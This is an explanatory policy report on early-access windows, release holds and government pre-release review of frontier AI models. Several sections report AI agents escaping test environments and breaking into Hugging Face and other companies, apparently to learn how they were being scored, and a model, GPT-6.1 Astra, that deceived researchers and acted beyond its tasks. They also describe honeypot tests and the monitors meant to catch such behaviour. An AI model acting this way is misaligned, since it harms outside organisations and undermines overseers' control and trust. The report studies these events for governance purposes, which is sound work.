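This is equivalent to Proposition 5 in the paper. The first part is the chance that protection arrives first if the window never closes. The second is the chance that at least one side has arrived by the time the window closes.

This calculation uses Commey's λ of 0.95 a year for attackers and assumes a μ of 4 a year for defenders, who would then need three months on average. No data support a μ of 4, which is the top of the range of 1 to 4 in Commey's main set of tests. His baseline is 2.5, or almost five months. The table also shows results for that baseline and for a μ of 1, the slowest rate in the range.

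| Length of window | μ = 4 (average of 3 months) | μ = 2.5 (almost 5 months) | μ = 1 (a year) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 14% | 9% | 4% |
| 30 days | 27% | 18% | 8% |
| 90 days | 57% | 42% | 20% |
| 180 days | 74% | 59% | 32% |
| No limit | 81% | 72% | 51% |

With μ at 4, a 90-day window gives defenders a 57% chance of a head start. Another 90 days adds 17 percentage points, and extending the window indefinitely adds only seven more. When a 90-day window fails, it is usually because it closes too early. In about 30% of all cases neither side has arrived by day 90, while attackers arrive first in about 14%.

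The middle column may be more realistic. In Landolt's game, a defender with Mythos Preview needs about ten weeks to ship a patch, and users need another nine to finish installing it. This total of nineteen weeks corresponds to a μ of about 2.7.

Constant rates simplify the mathematics but are a little unrealistic. They imply that a defender is as likely to finish on the first day as on any later day, but hardly anyone finds a flaw, fixes it and installs the fix that quickly. The figures for 14 days are therefore probably too high. Substitutes don't usually appear straight away either. If none could arrive within the first 90 days, the chance for a 90-day window would rise from 57% to 63%, so the delay before substitutes appear matters less than how fast the defenders are.

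Under the formula, a longer window is always better, because the formula leaves out the harm done by waiting. If each year of delay does society as much harm as a guaranteed head start would do good, it makes sense to end the window once another day would do more harm than good. This happens when μ × e^(−(μ+λ)τ) falls to 1. With μ at 4, that takes 102 days. If delay does twice as much harm, it takes 51 days.

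With μ at 1, the best window under the first of these costs is zero, because even the first day's benefit is no greater than its cost. If defenders are slow enough, the window's cost exceeds its benefit, so it would be better to help them install patches faster than to give them more time. Commey recommends tying the window to what defenders have done, such as testing patches and covering open-source components. This also guards against a programme that runs its full length without protecting much.

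### Giving defenders a reason to hurry

Defenders partly choose how fast they work. A bank with early access can assign two engineers to the job or twenty, and it may choose two if its customers would bear most of the loss from a breach. Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, studies how to combine an early-access window with liability, the share of the harm that the bank must pay for.

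In his model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to get in. The early-access window gives the bank time to find and repair flaws before an attack can begin, and liability determines how hard the bank works during that time.

Making the bank pay for only part of the harm is sometimes better than making it pay for all of it, even when there is an early-access window. An attacker who expects the bank to repair its software quickly has a reason to search faster, while there are still flaws to find. Higher liability can then make the bank spend more on extra defence than that defence saves in expected harm.

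A longer window weakens this objection, because the bank can do more of its repairs before the attacker gets the model. If the window is long enough, full liability is best. But a long window also makes everyone else wait for the model, so a shorter window with partial liability may be better overall. A regulator could therefore set the wrong liability rules if it doesn't know how long developers' windows will last.

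Gans also finds that when AI makes both sides better at searching, staged access becomes worthwhile in more situations, but the window doesn't necessarily have to be longer. A bigger jump in capability does lengthen the best window in *The Oracle's Gambit*, but there it widens the gap between the new model and the old one that the attacker still has, whereas in Gans's model both sides improve together.

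His results hold when the software has few flaws to begin with. That may be true of a well-maintained banking system, but probably not of a large, old open-source project. Liability also works only if the defender can pay. A volunteer who became liable for a widely used library might stop maintaining it.

### Waiting to learn about harms

A delay can be worthwhile even if nobody repairs anything, because people may learn during it how dangerous a technology is. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman find that when society learns about the risks of a technology like generative AI over time, it should adopt the technology gradually, typically starting slowly and then speeding up. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Companies don't follow the best path on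 their own when others bear part of the damage.

How long the window should last depends on how people learn about harms. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, observes that in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence about harm arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. He calls this "lab learning". If harms become visible only when people use the technology, society learns nothing by waiting.

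A two-period example using his set-up shows how much this changes. Suppose using a new technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period, but the technology has a 40% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 3. Benefits in the second period count for 90% of their value.

Using it in the first period loses 0.2 on average, since 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2. But suppose full use reveals whether it is harmful, and people can then stop. It has a 60% chance of proving safe and bringing a benefit of 1 in the second period, and that chance is worth 0.54 today. The expected total is a gain of 0.34, so it is better to start now despite the expected loss in the first period.

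If a laboratory could settle the question in the same time, waiting would be better, because society would avoid the loss of 0.2 and still have the 0.54. If adoption were irreversible, starting at full scale would lose 0.2 in the first period and another 0.18 in the second, because people would discover the harm but be unable to do anything about it.

With learning by use and the option to stop, full adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below about 49%. (The formula in the January 2024 manuscript would give 90%, but it has a minus sign where the paper's own expression for the payoff requires a plus.)

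In Gans's model, when adoption is irreversible and people learn by use, the best first step is to adopt at about 59% of full scale, given a 30% chance of harm and the other numbers unchanged. That much use gives a good chance of discovering a problem, and does less damage than full adoption if there is one. A staged release of open weights follows similar reasoning, although the developer can only guess at the right fraction.

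During a delay, a developer may learn a lot about one danger of an AI model and almost nothing about another. Testers can measure how well a model finds software flaws without releasing it, but it's harder to measure how it will affect schools or jobs, or how millions of people will try to get round its filters. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's paper, concludes that unless people are very worried to begin with, a pause makes sense only if they can learn about the harms during it.

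A trial in a sandbox, or controlled setting, is a middle way between waiting and full release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether a system needs such a trial or can go straight to the public. The regulator then uses the trial's results to approve the system or withdraw it. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers disagree about the risks and a regulator can't see what each developer really expects.

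A provider can withdraw a hosted model but cannot always undo the harm done with it, so reversibility is less simple in practice than in the two-period example. If attackers use the model to steal medical records in the first month, switching it off in the second does not get the records back. Gans's case for early use, which relies on learning by use, is reasonable for harms that stop when access stops, such as bad tutoring. Harms that remain after the model is withdrawn are closer to the irreversible case, even if the developer never publishes the weights.

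## Release holds: when a developer keeps a model back

A release hold mostly gives the developer time to work on its own model and the safeguards around it, while an early-access window gives other people time to repair their software. A developer can use both at once, as with Mythos Preview, or it can withhold the model from everyone except a few testers.

A release hold is useful only if the developer has a reason for starting it, does work that addresses that reason, and has a test to show whether the work succeeded.

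### From trigger to exit

OpenAI documented these steps in unusual detail for GPT-6 Astra. In early August 2026, its tests showed a large improvement in hacking and in programming tasks that the model carries out alone. On the night of August 6, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and write working exploits without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

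OpenAI tightened its controls before it was sure that Astra was Critical, and confirmed the rating on September 1 after 25 more days of testing. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also tried Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. If OpenAI had waited for these results before tightening its controls, staff would have used a Critical model under the old controls for more than three weeks.

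Meanwhile, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more requests for help attacking someone, and watched risky accounts more closely. To reduce the risk that Astra would take harmful actions nobody had asked for, the company also trained it to stay within its instructions and added monitors that read its reasoning and can interrupt it.

The hold was to end when, in OpenAI's words, the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Under the April 2025 version of the framework, the company's leadership decides whether the safeguards meet this standard, with a recommendation from an internal Safety Advisory Group and oversight from a board committee. Government agencies and outside safety organisations were also to test the model, but the decision remained with OpenAI.

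One OpenAI test shows how hard it is to say when a model is safe enough. OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks surrounded by "honeypots", tempting targets that a model might attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards in customers' versions, tried to reach these targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

The more runs testers complete without seeing misbehavior, the more confident they can be that it is rare. If they see none in n independent runs, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. (This comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for the rate p.) After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be 1%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another during the Hugging Face incident. At a rate of 1%, about a dozen agents in a group that size would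 misbehave. Testers would need some 30,000 clean runs to lower the limit to one in 10,000. Even then, the model might behave differently outside the test.

### What the companies' own rules require

Under its framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated High, the level below Critical. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development. That is why OpenAI had to slow work on Astra, as Axios reported when the hold began, and not just postpone its launch.

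The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for different dangers. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body accepts the case. That version also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

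Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy leaves more to the company's judgement, especially since February 2026, when Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause. The policy did not require Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview. When the company paused general release of new frontier models in the autumn, Amodei wrote that its misuse classifiers fell short of the standard "we believe more capable models require". Anthropic can raise or lower such a standard without breaking a published rule.

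A written threshold makes a bad result harder to ignore, because employees and outsiders can compare the company's decision with what it wrote. But a threshold only helps with dangers the company thought of, and only at the level it chose. In July, OpenAI had not rated any model Critical, so its framework's strictest rules for development did not apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. A month later, the company wrote that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, with stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

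### The holds of 2025 and 2026

| Model | Trigger | Length | Stated exit condition | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | OpenAI wanted more safety tests before a release it could not undo | About three weeks from mid-July 2025 | Completing the tests and a review of high-risk areas | OpenAI published the weights on August 5, 2025 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability | 27 days, from August 7 to September 3, 2026 | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Limited rollout |
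| GPT-6.1 Astra | The model went beyond its instructions in internal tests | No release; a successor came 50 days after news of the decision | Staying within its authorised scope and reporting its work properly | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026 |
| Anthropic's new frontier models | Misuse classifiers were below Anthropic's standard | Open-ended as of November 30, 2026 | Better classifiers | Pending |

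Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed the open-weight model on July 11, 2025, a few days before its planned launch. To simulate determined misuse before publishing the weights, OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It concluded that even these did not reach its High level. This was a sensible test for ending the hold, and much more informative than measuring how often the original model refuses dangerous requests, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it.

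Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) describes the restricted release that followed from the hold on GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI reserved the strongest security functions for a few testers. OpenAI also warned that its monitors might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. The company had met its condition for ending the hold by improving the safeguards and giving most customers less than the full model.

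GPT-6.1 Astra was due for release in October, but OpenAI reportedly cancelled it. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had hoped the model would be much better at working without human help. In internal tests, however, it disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. These faults are worse in a model that works alone for long periods, since nobody checks each step. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relays a similar account from the *New York Times*.

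A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model so far and singled out how well it kept to security restrictions and authorised scope. The next version fell short on keeping to scope. A good result evidently doesn't carry over to the next version, so a developer should repeat its tests after any substantial new training, even if the update looks minor.

OpenAI soon had a replacement for GPT-6.1, which several headlines said it had cancelled. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the replacement, GPT-6.2, as better at spreadsheets, slides and long professional tasks. It also reports that OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. The article doesn't compare the two versions on the behaviour that stopped GPT-6.1's release. Results for both on the same tests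 would be the best evidence that OpenAI had solved the problem.

Anthropic's pause in general release has no end date, and the condition for ending the delay to its next pretraining run is also loosely defined. Johnson quotes Amodei as saying that the delay could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

Amodei described the work in some detail. According to Mathur, Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, after several dozen earlier transfers. It had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These figures show that the company was making an effort, but it is hard to measure progress towards a goal from them because an outsider can't tell how many issues remain or whether the 18,000 included the most dangerous ones.

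Anthropic held back a model before it had any product to sell. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei recalled keeping the first Claude back for roughly six months. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that time.

### Could an outsider check the reason?

In each of these cases, the public had to rely on the company's explanation or on press reports about its internal tests. A delay can have other causes, such as a disappointing model or too few computers to serve it to customers. Altman had already postponed the open-weight model once, in June 2025, because researchers had found something he thought was worth adding. He postponed it again, this time for safety tests, on the same day that the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2, a strong open-weight competitor. OpenAI may have needed the tests and also welcomed the extra time.

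Safety and quality are hard to separate in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI objected partly to how the model reported its work to users. Misleading reports could hide a dangerous action, and they also make a model worse at ordinary office work. Either concern was a good reason to hold the model back.

A hold is some evidence that the company is sincere, because it hurts the company's business. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its September pause in training and evaluation came at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic announced its delays only 11 days after its shares began trading, when many investors would presumably have preferred news of a launch. Scripps News put Anthropic's value at about $1.3 trillion by then, down from $2 trillion on the first day of trading.

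But a public delay can also help a company. Amodei writes in his essay that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. A reputation for caution evidently helps with hiring, and it may also help with customers and legislators.

People with access to internal records could check much more. Anthropic has brought in evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture with what it calls "employee-like access". The blogger thezvi welcomes this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks the access falls short of the promise because companies also want to protect their trade secrets. He is also sceptical of published risk reports, since a company could probably satisfy the rules without taking them seriously. He gives the example of Anthropic,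 which wrote a framework to comply with California law that is separate from the policy it actually follows.

Evaluators can't know executives' motives for holding back a model, so it would be better to ask them whether the model failed a safety test before the company announced the hold and whether the later version passed the same test. If both are true, the hold reduced a risk, and it matters less whether the company was also waiting for more computers. Evaluators need access to both versions to make this comparison, so the developer should keep a copy of a model it decides not to release.

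OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors have comparable standards. It has decided to publish how its models' perplexity changes over time, although this is commercially sensitive. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. A value of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely next pieces of text. A long period with little change would support a company's claim to have slowed down, though it wouldn't show the reason. Companies' figures would be comparable only if they measured perplexity on the same text and in the same units.

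### What a hold leaves running

A release hold does not limit a developer's own tests, and the Hugging Face break-in began during one. OpenAI's agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) got out of their controlled environment while the company was measuring how well they could exploit software flaws. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also broke into four other services, which it does not name. METR found that about 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scoring them. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on July 21, about a week after Hugging Face detected the intrusion, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

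Nobody had asked the agents to attack another company. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, its models were better guarded when customers used them than when the company tested them. OpenAI had focused its internal monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was staff use of frontier models and large training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools.

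A developer that holds a model back usually tests it more, sometimes with the safeguards off, to learn the worst the model can do. If the test environment is poorly secured, the extra weeks of testing increase the chance of an accident, which complicates the case for a hold. The developer should secure the environment before starting the extra tests.

Other developers had similar accidents. KTVU reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its models had hacked three organisations, and that Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a test in May. Meta's Muse also hacked a company during cybersecurity testing, after a configuration mistake gave it internet access. In September, an internal OpenAI model bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* links OpenAI's pause in training and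 evaluation to that incident.

Developers can reduce this risk by restricting their own use of a model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company did this after the Hugging Face incident. It temporarily stopped running code and using internet tools, then quickly restored a more limited way to run code. It reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume, giving priority to safety and alignment research. On August 18, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

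OpenAI also began monitoring all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools. Detectors check the model's internal activity continuously and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough automated investigators. The company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a problem. If the system has found a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

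People will probably stop a serious violation about an hour after the monitors flag it. That is much faster than in July, when OpenAI did not know about a violation for a week. But agents can do a lot in an hour, so the company still needs barriers that work without human intervention. The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

Anthropic restricted its internal work too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, describes it as the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. Anthropic said it had also halted external hacking evaluations. Amodei disclosed in November that the company had limited staff use of one frontier model.

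Anthropic will also try a 14-day wait before using a newly trained frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. The wait gives the company time to find problems before the model influences its successors. The wait seems to leave staff free to use the model for other work. Two weeks may be too short to find faults that emerge only in everyday use, as the worst ones in Mythos Preview did.

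### The gap between the developer and the public

During a hold, the developer may use a better model than anyone else has, and the public may know little about it. On November 30, the day Amodei wrote about the pause in general release, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, which two major encryption standards rely on.

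This gap stays the same size if holds are equally long and progress is steady. Suppose a developer's best model gains one unit of capability a month, and staff use each version as soon as it is ready. If the developer holds every version for two months, the public is always two units behind. The gap grows if the holds get longer or progress speeds up. At two units a month, the same two-month hold leaves the public four units behind. A pause in training narrows the gap by letting the public catch up while the internal model stays the same. Anthropic's release pause should therefore widen the gap, while its delay to pretraining should eventually narrow it.

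A company that uses its best model to develop the next one may make faster progress. *AI Behind Closed Doors* discusses this use and two other features of internal deployment. The model may have different safeguards from the public version, and people or AI systems inside the company have privileged access to it. The primer's main concerns are that a company could lose control of such a system, or that a small group could use it to gain power without outsiders noticing. A release hold doesn't prevent either outcome, and a long hold gives both more time to develop.

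Whether a wide gap between a developer's strongest model and the public's is bad depends on who has access to the stronger one. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* considers a strategy of always releasing late, so that selected defenders have much stronger models than the public does. This might be the best protection against catastrophic misuse in the near term, but it would be expensive and require a lot of discipline. If a developer held models back for a year and then released a much stronger one, the delay could make things worse, because people would have to adapt to several improvements at once without having practised on the models in between.

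According to the post, attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, but a model can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders much. If those refusals are reliable, a long hold is easier to avoid for biology. Refusing hacking requests hinders defenders too, so early access matters more there.

When a developer holds a model back, it can share information about the model more easily than access to it. Developers usually publish a model's system card at launch, and OpenAI promised to do this for Astra. Under this practice, a hold also delays the information, and outsiders may never see the results for a version that the company abandons. Anthropic, however, published a long system card for Mythos Preview without making the model generally available. A developer could publish a card whenever it begins to use a new frontier model widely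 inside the company, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

### Reporting rules for internal use

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, already requires large frontier developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, and the state can keep them confidential. Developers must publish a longer report on a new model only when they make it available to others, so a hold postpones that report.

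The hold on GPT-6 Astra lasted 27 days and could have started and ended between two quarterly summaries. Officials who relied on those summaries would then have learned of the danger after OpenAI had begun the rollout. A brief notice within a few days of the trigger would be more useful. It could name the capability that caused concern, the limits on internal use and the test the developer plans to use before release.

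Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. It is less clear how far the European Union's rules cover a model that only its developer uses.

California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Its definition is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injures nobody, like the one at Hugging Face, may not qualify.

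## Government control before release

A developer that holds back its own model also decides when to release it. A government can take over part of that decision. The mildest way is to require the developer to notify officials that a powerful model is coming. The developer may then release it as planned. Officials get time to warn hospitals or banks, but they need some other legal power to stop the release.

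A government can also ask for a voluntary review window, in which officials test the model for a limited time before others get it. The developer can decline, and it can release the model whatever the tests show.

Stricter designs place binding requirements on developers. A government can set a standard that every model has to meet and punish companies that release models that don't meet it. US car makers, for example, certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator mostly checks afterwards. A government can also keep the power to refuse a release, as the US does with aircraft. A new type of airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design.

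If an agency is understaffed, relying on notice or a voluntary window lets dangerous models through, while requiring its approval for every model delays harmless ones. A possible compromise is to give the agency a deadline for blocking a release. If it doesn't act by then, the developer can release the model.

### The executive order of June 2026

The United States chose a voluntary window for reviewing models before release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack and to design a framework for reviewing the strongest ones. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models".

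Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still working on is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with the government.

The 30 days therefore come before the early-access stage. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, a summary for universities, describes them as days before public release, which understates how long the government's head start could be. The order sets no length for the early-access stage. Anthropic's partners had nine weeks between the launch of Project Glasswing and the release of Fable 5. If a developer followed the 30 days with early access of that length, the government would have the model about three months before the public. The order also doesn't fit a developer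 that publishes its weights to everyone at once, because there is no early-access stage to count back from.

An earlier draft, from May, allowed up to 90 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. EDUCAUSE reports that industry representatives argued a long review would slow product releases. The signed order also added the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses the government's main AI testing centre, to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

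Thirty days looks like a compromise between the two sides rather than an estimate of how long testing takes. OpenAI's staff, who knew the model well, needed 25 days to confirm that Astra had reached its top hacking level. Fourteen days would probably have been too short for outsiders to do the same, and 30 leaves them little time to spare.

The order's section on frontier models explicitly does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this limit applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer that thinks reviewers have treated it unfairly can't sue under the order.

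The order also sets no pass mark for the tests, and it does not require the developer to fix anything or the government to act if the results are bad. The designation depends only on hacking ability, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, lists three ways a dangerous model could still be released: a major developer declines to take part, officials define covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to find the problem. It adds that attackers could target federal systems that hold sensitive details about many companies' models. The order also provides no new money.

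### GPT-5.6 and the request to OpenAI

The government tried to influence a release before the framework existed. On June 24, 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman told staff that the government had asked the company to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of trusted partners first. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, so the concern was probably hacking.

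Altman told staff that during the GPT-5.6 preview the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI made the model generally available 15 days later, on July 9.

The order lets a developer work with the government to select partners. The GPT-5.6 preview went further, because each customer apparently needed official approval. An official with that power can turn away a particular company, for good or bad reasons, even though the model itself needs no licence. Because the framework wasn't ready, there were no agreed criteria for approving customers and no published deadline for ending the preview.

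The order did not legally require OpenAI to comply, but refusing would have been risky. The same administration had forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, and both were still off when OpenAI received its request. Similar treatment was possible, and it would have hurt OpenAI far more than a two-week preview. The government is also a large potential customer for AI companies, and a company that ignored a security warning would look reckless if someone then used its model in an attack.

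OpenAI agreed, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. The company may also have thought the request sensible, since it had experience of limited previews and two weeks is short compared with Anthropic's nine. One case doesn't prove that the government coerced anyone. But at the end of July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary among the open questions. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look at how the action against Anthropic affects other companies' compliance.

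A request that a company can't safely refuse is in some ways worse than a legal power. A statute would normally specify which models it covers, how long officials have to act and how to appeal. With an informal request, the company gets none of this, and the public may learn of the request only because someone leaks what was said at a staff meeting.

The public also cannot tell whether the preview made anyone safer, because neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have published what partners found or fixed in those 15 days.

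### What the government has built since

Officials and companies were negotiating the framework while GPT-5.6 was in preview. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that they were discussing benchmarks, timelines and who could have access, and that an announcement might come within a week. About a month later, on August 3, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the framework was finished and that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day.

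The White House did not publish its framework for testing AI models. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

There are good reasons to classify the tests. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a list of hacking tasks that worry the NSA would interest attackers. These reasons don't apply to the review procedure, so the government could safely tell companies how to apply, how long a review takes and what happens when they disagree with the result.

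Testing capacity is a bigger problem. The Commerce Department's testing centre, renamed several times, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The centre says it has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased models, according to the newsletter AI Central. Pre-release testing began before the order, under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave the centre access to major new models before and after release.

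The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that in November the centre had an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government had hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement had resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute was filling in. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

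On October 16 the centre's parent institute, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling accidents during training and testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions nobody instructed and breaks its operator's restrictions. That definition would include the Hugging Face break-in, which may fall outside California's narrower one. The agencies also advise companies to begin or resume a risky training run only when their leadership is satisfied with the risk assessment, which leaves the decision to the company.

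In late September the administration turned to self-policing. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, sees this as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, under which the government itself was to examine models. The companies promised four layers of checks:

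- controls on models during training and use;
- an internal team to test the controls;
- an outside auditor;
- an independent committee of the board to read the audits and make the company fix problems.

The Accord has no enforcement mechanism, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). At a meeting on December 3, the companies agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by December 31, and minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The board committees will "aim" to have met by then too. An auditor could help settle whether a company had good reason to hold back or release a model, but the company chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody outside the company has to approve the release.

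### What the law requires elsewhere

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of some models both to give notice and to meet a standard. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or of knowing that it will, which can be well before training ends. It must also test the model, including by attacking it, reduce serious risks, and protect the weights from theft. Developers that signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also agreed to send a safety report, normally by the time the model goes on the market.

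These duties apply to foreign developers that place a model on the European market, as CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before release, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that is unsure whether its safeguards are good enough therefore has a reason to wait.

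Separate EU rules will require a check before certain high-risk AI products, such as software for screening job applicants, go on sale. These rules apply based on a product's intended use, unlike the systemic-risk rules, which cover the underlying model. The EU has postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone products and August 2028 for AI built into goods such as machinery.

China comes closest to having the power to refuse a release. Under rules from 2023, a company that wants to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. In practice, the regulator can keep a chatbot off the market by not completing the registration. The accompanying technical standard sets a minimum of 95% refusals on questions the model should refuse and a maximum of 5% on questions it should answer. The second limit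 is a good idea because a model that refused everything would otherwise pass. But most of the test concerns what the model says, including about politics, and is little use for finding out whether it can hack into a bank. The rules also don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

The US has no comprehensive federal AI law, and states have been trying to fill the gap. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) counts more than 1,800 AI bills in 46 state legislatures. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a report at release, but the report doesn't need the state's approval. Large developers must use it to summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

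The New York legislature's first version of the RAISE Act would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped the ban and follows California's approach. Anthropic backed the New York and California laws, as well as Illinois's SB 315, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* also classes as a transparency measure.

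| Place | What the developer has to do by release | Can officials stop the release in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States (federal) | Nothing; it may offer up to 30 days of access | Not under the June order |
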